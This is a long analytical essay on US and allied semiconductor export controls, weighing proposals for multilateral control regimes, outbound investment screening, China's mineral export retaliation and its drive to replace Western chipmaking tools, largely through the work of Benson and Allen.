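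But the ETSR's breadth would make it harder to set up. Benson notes in the same commentary that EU member states control national security policy while the European Commission controls trade policy. An institution covering both would need the consent of Brussels and of national governments that have guarded their powers over export licences. The United States would have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the Commerce Department runs export controls and the Treasury leads on investment.

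Voting rules are another difficulty. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, wanted "a fifth mechanism" alongside Wassenaar and the three regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, and suggested that it might not need consensus. That would prevent another Russian veto, but it would also let other members outvote the Dutch government on sales by ASML, the Netherlands' most valuable company. A small group of close allies might keep consensus and still act quickly if its members already agreed about China.

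A formal regime would also be public, and some allies would rather cooperate quietly. Wonho Yeon, writing on South Korea in the 2023 CSIS collection, called for "increased (but quiet)" coordination with Washington. Benson has come to give discretion more weight. In 2026 she argued against the MATCH Act partly because she sees value in letting allies restrict sales discreetly. An institution with published members and rules could lose some of that value even if everyone joined willingly.

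### Rival designs and the China trade objection

Other analysts wanted to build on the Russia coalition quickly. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Weinstein proposed a new regime of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies that produce advanced technology. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued that within months the allies had set up information sharing, joint enforcement and personal contacts among officials that would normally have taken years. Their argument is strongest on working habits, because officials who already share intelligence about Russian shell companies could do the same for Chinese ones. It is weaker on political will, for the reason Reinsch and Benson gave the same month.

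Reinsch later took a different approach with two other CSIS colleagues, Denamiel and Schleich. Their *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* proposes a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies with three pillars: rules of governance, capacity building and controls. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies* that the regime would include "mini-sectoral regimes". These would let the countries that matter for quantum computing agree on controls without waiting for those that matter for biotechnology.

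Benson co-wrote the first report in that series but not this final one, though she has shown some sympathy for the sectoral idea. She and Putnam wrote that a successful deal with the Netherlands and Japan would amount to a "mini export control regime" for advanced semiconductors and show that such regimes were possible. They left open whether a series of them was the best supplement to Wassenaar.

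All these designs face the objection that allies who trade heavily with China will not join. An article in China-US Focus argues that China's economic ties with American allies in Europe and Asia make it very different from the Soviet Union. A new regime would therefore probably have less support than CoCom did, and milder restrictions. Reinsch accepts much of this in *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, writing that cutting off selected exports to China would cost far more than it did with Russia, and that China is more able and willing to retaliate. He still thinks a new regime is worth attempting but warns of a "long slog".

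The objection seems right about broad regimes but too pessimistic about narrow ones. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict tools that their companies were selling to China, at a real cost, but the list was short and only a few countries had to agree. That favours small sectoral regimes over the ETSR, at least as a first step. Their weakness is that they lack the compensation a wider institution could offer.

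### The Trade and Technology Council

The US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, was the closest thing to a transatlantic institution for this work. It brought together cabinet-level officials and had ten working groups, including one on export controls and another on investment screening. Benson judged that these two had produced particularly close cooperation. She also valued the staff contacts it created, which might not otherwise have existed on that scale.

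She was less impressed by its formal results. Her 2024 commentary refers to "repeated failures to produce concrete and binding outcomes", and one of the clearer achievements it lists is a shared vocabulary of 65 AI terms. The two sides often avoided disagreement over China by not naming it. In CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden*, Benson and Mouradian counted only two mentions of China in the May 2023 joint statement, although phrases such as "non-market policies" plainly referred to Beijing. This reluctance to name China made it unlikely that the two sides would use the forum to agree on a presumption of denial for Chinese chip factories.

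Benson nevertheless wanted to make the council permanent. In a 2024 commentary, she suggested that the United States and the EU could combine export controls, investment screening and supply chain security in a new institution, an idea close to a two-party ETSR. She and Mouradian had warned in 2023 that nobody should take the TTC for granted, because the 2024 elections might turn both sides inward.

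That warning was well founded. Ministers met again in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 but did not turn the council into a permanent institution. In January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (Belton and Gruenig, 2025) set out scenarios for what might happen to it. When Benson described Washington's dealings with its allies that October, she did not mention the council.

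### Screening American investment in China

In *Outbound Investment Controls*, an interview by Schneider and Hauser (2023), Benson and the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed another gap left by export controls. American companies could not send China the software or machines for making advanced chips, but American investors could fund Chinese companies trying to develop such tools. On 9 August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to create a programme covering investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

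Benson and Gregory Allen reviewed the plan in CSIS's *A New National Security Instrument*. The Treasury would ban some transactions, including those involving advanced chip production and chipmaking tools. For others, investors would only have to notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing. Benson told her interviewers that because notification came after the deal, its purpose was clearly to collect information. The government had little information about these investments. A congressional committee chairman put American investment in Chinese firms with military ties at more than $200 billion, but Benson and Allen considered the figure nearly impossible to confirm.

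They expected the programme to cover few transactions and thought American money had had minimal influence on Chinese AI. They supported it mainly because it closed a gap in the government's powers and could stop investors from passing on managerial help and contacts along with their money. Benson also saw a drawback. Investors learn about the companies they fund, so as they withdraw, Washington knows less about where China might be pulling ahead.

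They were also doubtful about allied support. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had their own screening systems but rarely used them, and EU member states did not want to give Brussels more authority over investment. The G7 had said only that such measures "could be important".

The Treasury's outbound screening rules took effect on 2 January 2025, slightly later than Benson and Allen had expected, and Congress wrote outbound screening into law through the defence act of December 2025. This is one of the tools that Benson wanted allies to coordinate, and it shows that Washington can build a lasting system at home much more easily than it can get other governments to copy it.

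### The turn to bilateral bargaining

By October 2025, Benson was saying that the US government had largely lost interest in multilateral regimes. She told Institut Montaigne that countries no longer agreed on which technologies were worth controlling. She read the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as showing that Washington wanted to avoid long multilateral negotiations and hold one-on-one talks instead, where it could extract larger concessions.

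She saw the same approach in trade policy. The United States was putting economic security provisions into agreements with Britain, Mexico and Canada, and had asked Mexico and Canada to screen investment much as it does. The focus was moving from export controls towards a common North American tariff wall against Chinese imports. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a related change, in which governments negotiate export controls as part of trade deals. That makes the controls less credible as security measures, because an ally asked to give up sales for security reasons may suspect that Washington will later trade the restriction away.

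Bilateral deals also do little to prevent backfilling unless their terms match. Benson expected Washington to issue more rules claiming authority over foreign companies, often effective immediately and with less regard for whether partners could apply them. The MATCH Act fits her forecast in that it would claim authority over foreign companies, but it came from Congress and would give allies several months to comply.

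The United States had also reduced its own capacity to run the system. Benson said that BIS had significantly fewer staff than a year earlier. Her figures of 218 people and around 30,000 licence applications come to about 138 applications per person, and more per licensing officer if the 218 include enforcement and administrative staff. In 2022 the CSIS report on enforcement had recommended giving BIS an extra $44.6 million a year, including money for 48 new enforcement positions. Benson added that political officials were now handling decisions that technical staff had traditionally made through analysis. Hiring more analysts would reduce the workload without returning those decisions to technical staff.

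## Chinese retaliation and the drive to replace Western technology

Even if allies match every American rule, China can retaliate or learn to do without their products. In their essay for Allen's 2023 collection, Benson and Mouradian listed three drawbacks of the October 7 controls: lost revenue for American companies, Chinese retaliation, and "designing out", in which companies build supply chains free of American parts.

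### Lost revenue and designing out

American toolmakers expected large losses. Lam Research and KLA had issued warnings for 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose nearly $400 million in a single quarter.

The three firms' revenue still grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to company accounts that Gregory Allen, Benson's co-author on the Dutch and Japanese deal, gathered for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The 2024 figure is an estimate. The warnings could still have been right, because a company can lose sales of advanced tools while selling more old ones. Allen also thinks Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling ahead of further controls. If so, some of this revenue came from purchases they would otherwise have made later.

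American factories lost more than the companies did. In 2021 the three firms' tool sales in China were worth 1.6 times as much as the tools shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the firms were increasingly supplying China from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

Benson and Mouradian gave commercial satellites in the 1990s as their example of designing out. Companies have more reason to design out American parts when Washington claims authority over foreign products, since a single American component can bring a whole machine under US law. Industry sources later told Allen that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States, which is good evidence for the 2023 warning. But China's aim is broader than escaping American law. A later CSIS series describes a strategy of replacing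 allied technology as well, which would include Dutch and Japanese machines.

### The "warning shot"

In May 2023 China banned the American company Micron's memory chips from its critical infrastructure. Micron made about 20 percent of its sales in China. In July China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Buyers had to explain how they would use the metals and wait for approval, according to ORF America's *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls*. Benson and Mouradian put China's share of the world's low-purity gallium capacity at over 86 percent and its share of refined germanium production at over 67 percent.

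They called the licences mostly a "warning shot" because other countries could expand production fairly easily. They also cited CSIS research that found Chinese economic coercion usually backfires by discouraging countries from closer ties. Benson added in her October 2023 CSIS commentary that China intended to approve exports unless they would directly harm its national security.

In the same commentary, she judged that China would almost certainly react to the updated US chip rules, but probably not in kind. American officials had briefed their Chinese counterparts, so the rules were no surprise, and China's weak economy made it risky to frighten off investors.

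Days later, on 20 October, China announced that it would require export licences for certain graphite products. Benson and her CSIS colleague Thibault Denamiel analysed the move in *China's New Graphite Restrictions*. China refined more than 90 percent of the world's graphite, a key material in electric car batteries. Benson's forecast failed almost immediately if "in kind" meant another export control, but it held if the phrase meant something as severe as the American rules, because the licences applied to every country and China could still approve most sales. Benson and Denamiel leaned towards the milder reading, that China might be using the licences to send a signal.

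### China's controls since 2024

| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Restrictions on antimony exports | Gallium, germanium and graphite licences |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | US blacklisting of 140 Chinese chip companies |
| January 2025 | Controls on technology for extracting gallium | The same US measures |
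| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | New US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Controls on more rare earths and on foreign goods containing them | A US rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates |
| November 2025 | One-year pause of the October controls and the mineral ban | Trump–Xi summit in South Korea |
| February 2026 | Controls on certain Japanese organisations | Dispute over Japan's defence policy |
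| June 2026 | Blacklisting of two US rare earth companies | Updated Pentagon list of Chinese military companies |
| November 2026 | Pauses extended into January 2027 | Continuing trade talks |

Benson and Mouradian fairly described the first gallium and germanium licences as a "warning shot", and CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* later used the same phrase. But they were too optimistic about other suppliers. By 2024 China made 98 percent of the world's low-purity gallium. Producers recover the metal mainly while processing aluminium ore, and one Chinese company produces up to 90 percent of the resin used to do this cheaply. China restricted that technology in January 2025, and by May gallium cost over 150 percent more in Rotterdam than before the controls.

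The licences also affected American buyers more than Benson had expected. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* reports that China had sent the United States no gallium or germanium metal in the year before it formally banned those exports. American companies could still buy from countries such as Japan and Germany, but much of that supply was made from Chinese gallium.

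The December 2024 ban was retaliation in kind by almost any definition. China announced it a day after the new US chip restrictions, and it was the first of China's mineral controls to single out the United States. The rare earth licences of April 2025 instead helped make up for the limits of retaliating with tariffs. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that matching American tariffs could not do equal damage, because China exports more to the United States than it imports.

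In October 2025 China claimed authority over the whole AI chip supply chain, according to Schneider and Ottinger (2025) in *EMERGENCY POD*. The claim resembled the foreign direct product rule, but it was based on Chinese minerals instead of American technology.

These later controls weaken Benson's reasoning, since a weak economy did not stop China from escalating, but they do not refute her forecast, which concerned only the weeks after one set of rules. They also count against the idea that Chinese coercion usually backfires. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests that China's countermeasures may have helped persuade Washington to negotiate in May 2025, although the rare earth licences also delayed deliveries to other countries.

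Diplomacy has restrained China more recently. In November 2026 BIS (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips, addressing the cloud computing gap that Benson identified in 2023. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But a week later the ministry extended the pause of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the separate pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls runs to 10 January.

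These pauses are short, and China has kept its ban on dual-use exports to the US military. It also still uses blacklists. In June it blacklisted MP Materials, a rare earth producer in which the Pentagon is a major investor, two weeks after the Pentagon updated its own list (FDD (2026)).

### From Huawei's phone to the 50 percent rule

In September 2023 Benson and Mouradian reported that Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to replace foreign technology faster. In her October commentary Benson discussed Huawei's new 7-nanometre phone chip, made by SMIC. She wrote that the controls would be less effective if China could make such chips efficiently and at scale, but would still make production slower and more expensive if it could not.

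The doubts at the time were about manufacturing. SMIC had no EUV machines and relied on multiple patterning with DUV ones. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* reported that as few as 15 percent of the chips on each wafer might work. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of millions of high-end dies for Huawei suggests that China has since increased production. That largely answers Benson's question about scale, but not the one about efficiency.

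By 2026 Benson was more worried that controls would speed up China's efforts to replace Western technology. In their CSIS paper on the MATCH Act, she and Linafelter cite a Chinese "50 percent rule" from December 2025 that they say requires chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. But *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, says the rule applies only when a company adds capacity and that China has not published it. Officials make exceptions for advanced production lines if no domestic tool is available, according to The Decoder.

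Benson and Linafelter also write that domestic lithography meets only about 1 percent of China's needs. That figure predates July 2026, when Chen (2026) reported in *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* that China had begun manufacturing its own immersion machines. Park (박, 2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*, gives planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but their precision and yield are still unproven. Bank of America estimated that even the full 2027 target would cost ASML only 2.4 percent of its revenue.

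China has made more progress with other tools. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that domestic tools made up about 35 percent of those installed in Chinese factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. But Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, finds that the toolmakers' profit margins have mostly not kept up with sales.

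### Nexperia and the memory shortage

Benson and Linafelter use Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to show how retaliation can spread. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. They write that the Dutch government took control of Nexperia partly because of American pressure connected with the rule, which Washington later delayed. China retaliated, and the disruption shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Nexperia's chips are older, inexpensive and well outside the October 7 thresholds, but car factories cannot finish vehicles without them.

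Benson and Linafelter fear a similar effect in memory chips, which are already scarce because of AI. They expect data centres to account for 70 percent of demand in 2026, and report that prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter. China's main producers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML. They argue that if the MATCH Act cut these companies off from new machines or servicing, output would fall and prices would rise further, hurting the American AI industry that Washington wants to promote.

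Benson and Linafelter's argument is stronger for phones and ordinary servers than for AI processors. They emphasise high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to those processors, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lead that market. Park reports forecasts that CXMT will struggle to mass-produce even the older versions within two or three years. Losing Chinese supply could still raise the price of AI memory if other producers moved capacity to ordinary memory chips. Benson and Linafelter do not estimate how much output would fall, so the size of the risk is unclear. Relying on CXMT and YMTC to relieve the shortage would also give China another product it could withhold.

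### Sales as leverage, and Benson's advice to Europe

Benson and Linafelter conclude that the United States should respond to China's ambitions by exporting more critical technology there. They appeal to "strategic indispensability", which means gaining influence over others by making products they need. A country that has already stopped selling those products can no longer threaten to withhold them. In 2023 Benson and Mouradian had made the more modest point that losing market share would leave Washington knowing less about Chinese industry.

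This kind of leverage is hard to use without losing it, because a customer who is cut off, or expects to be, has a reason to find a substitute. China faces the same problem with minerals, and Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that America's chip controls will outlast China's rare earth leverage. Benson and Linafelter do not give an example of a concession that the United States won from China by continuing to sell chipmaking tools, or say which technologies would remain too dangerous to export.

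In October 2025, Benson told Institut Montaigne that neither the United States nor China could make the advanced technologies they need without certain European companies. She advised the EU to make this leverage better known, prepare its response to Chinese retaliation in advance and take a "deterrence-focused stance", since many American companies had been caught off guard. She also suggested that Europe reconsider whether its export controls should stay neutral between countries.

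Deterrence would let Europe benefit from ASML's position without stopping sales. But it would work only if China believed the EU would act together, and member states decide on export licences separately. In the 2023 collection, Ghiretti and Hmaidi warned that China could single out one country, and that the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for responding to economic pressure, only partly solved this. An explicit threat to withhold ASML's machines would also give China another reason to build its own.

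### Allen's case that China would do it anyway

Allen argues in his CSIS study that no change in American or allied policy would persuade China to give up replacing foreign chipmaking tools. In 2006, China called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015, it set detailed targets, including domestic immersion lithography before 2025 and EUV before 2030. The immersion machines of July 2026 therefore came later than the target China had set before the modern controls began in 2018.

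His market data weaken the argument that the controls drove China to replace Western technology. Research spending by the largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before the restrictions and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15 percent by another estimate. China also came to dominate solar cell manufacturing, even though the United States did not restrict the equipment used for it.

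Allen does accept that American actions increased China's determination. Washington restricted chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and the next year YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls yet applied to it. More than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this. The example supports Benson's case by showing that fear of controls can change what companies buy, but it also weakens her case because that fear would probably persist after a decision to resume sales.

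Benson wrote in 2023 that China's campaign long predated the Biden administration, so the disagreement is about its speed. Allen is more convincing about China's goal, which has persisted under both loose and strict American policies, but its persistence does not show whether controls help China reach it sooner.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

If controls speed up replacement, Chinese companies should gain the most market share in tools whose foreign supply is restricted. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds that in 2025 Chinese companies gained share in several kinds of fabrication tool but lost it in assembly, testing and packaging equipment. This gives Benson some support, because US controls concentrate on fabrication. But lithography remains one of China's weakest areas despite strict controls, which fits Allen's view that technical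 difficulty matters most. A fair test would compare restricted and unrestricted tools of similar difficulty.

Washington began allowing some Nvidia H200 exports in 2026, which offers another test of whether sales preserve Chinese dependence. If they do, Chinese companies should buy the chips and invest less in domestic ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. This supports Allen's view, though chipmakers in China have continued to buy many foreign tools.

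The exceptions to the 50 percent rule may provide the clearest evidence. Benson and Linafelter will have a stronger case if officials still let factories import ASML's machines because they work better, even after a usable Chinese machine appears. If officials withdraw the exceptions at that point, foreign sales preserve leverage only until China has a substitute. The 20 domestic immersion machines planned for 2027 should begin to show which is happening.
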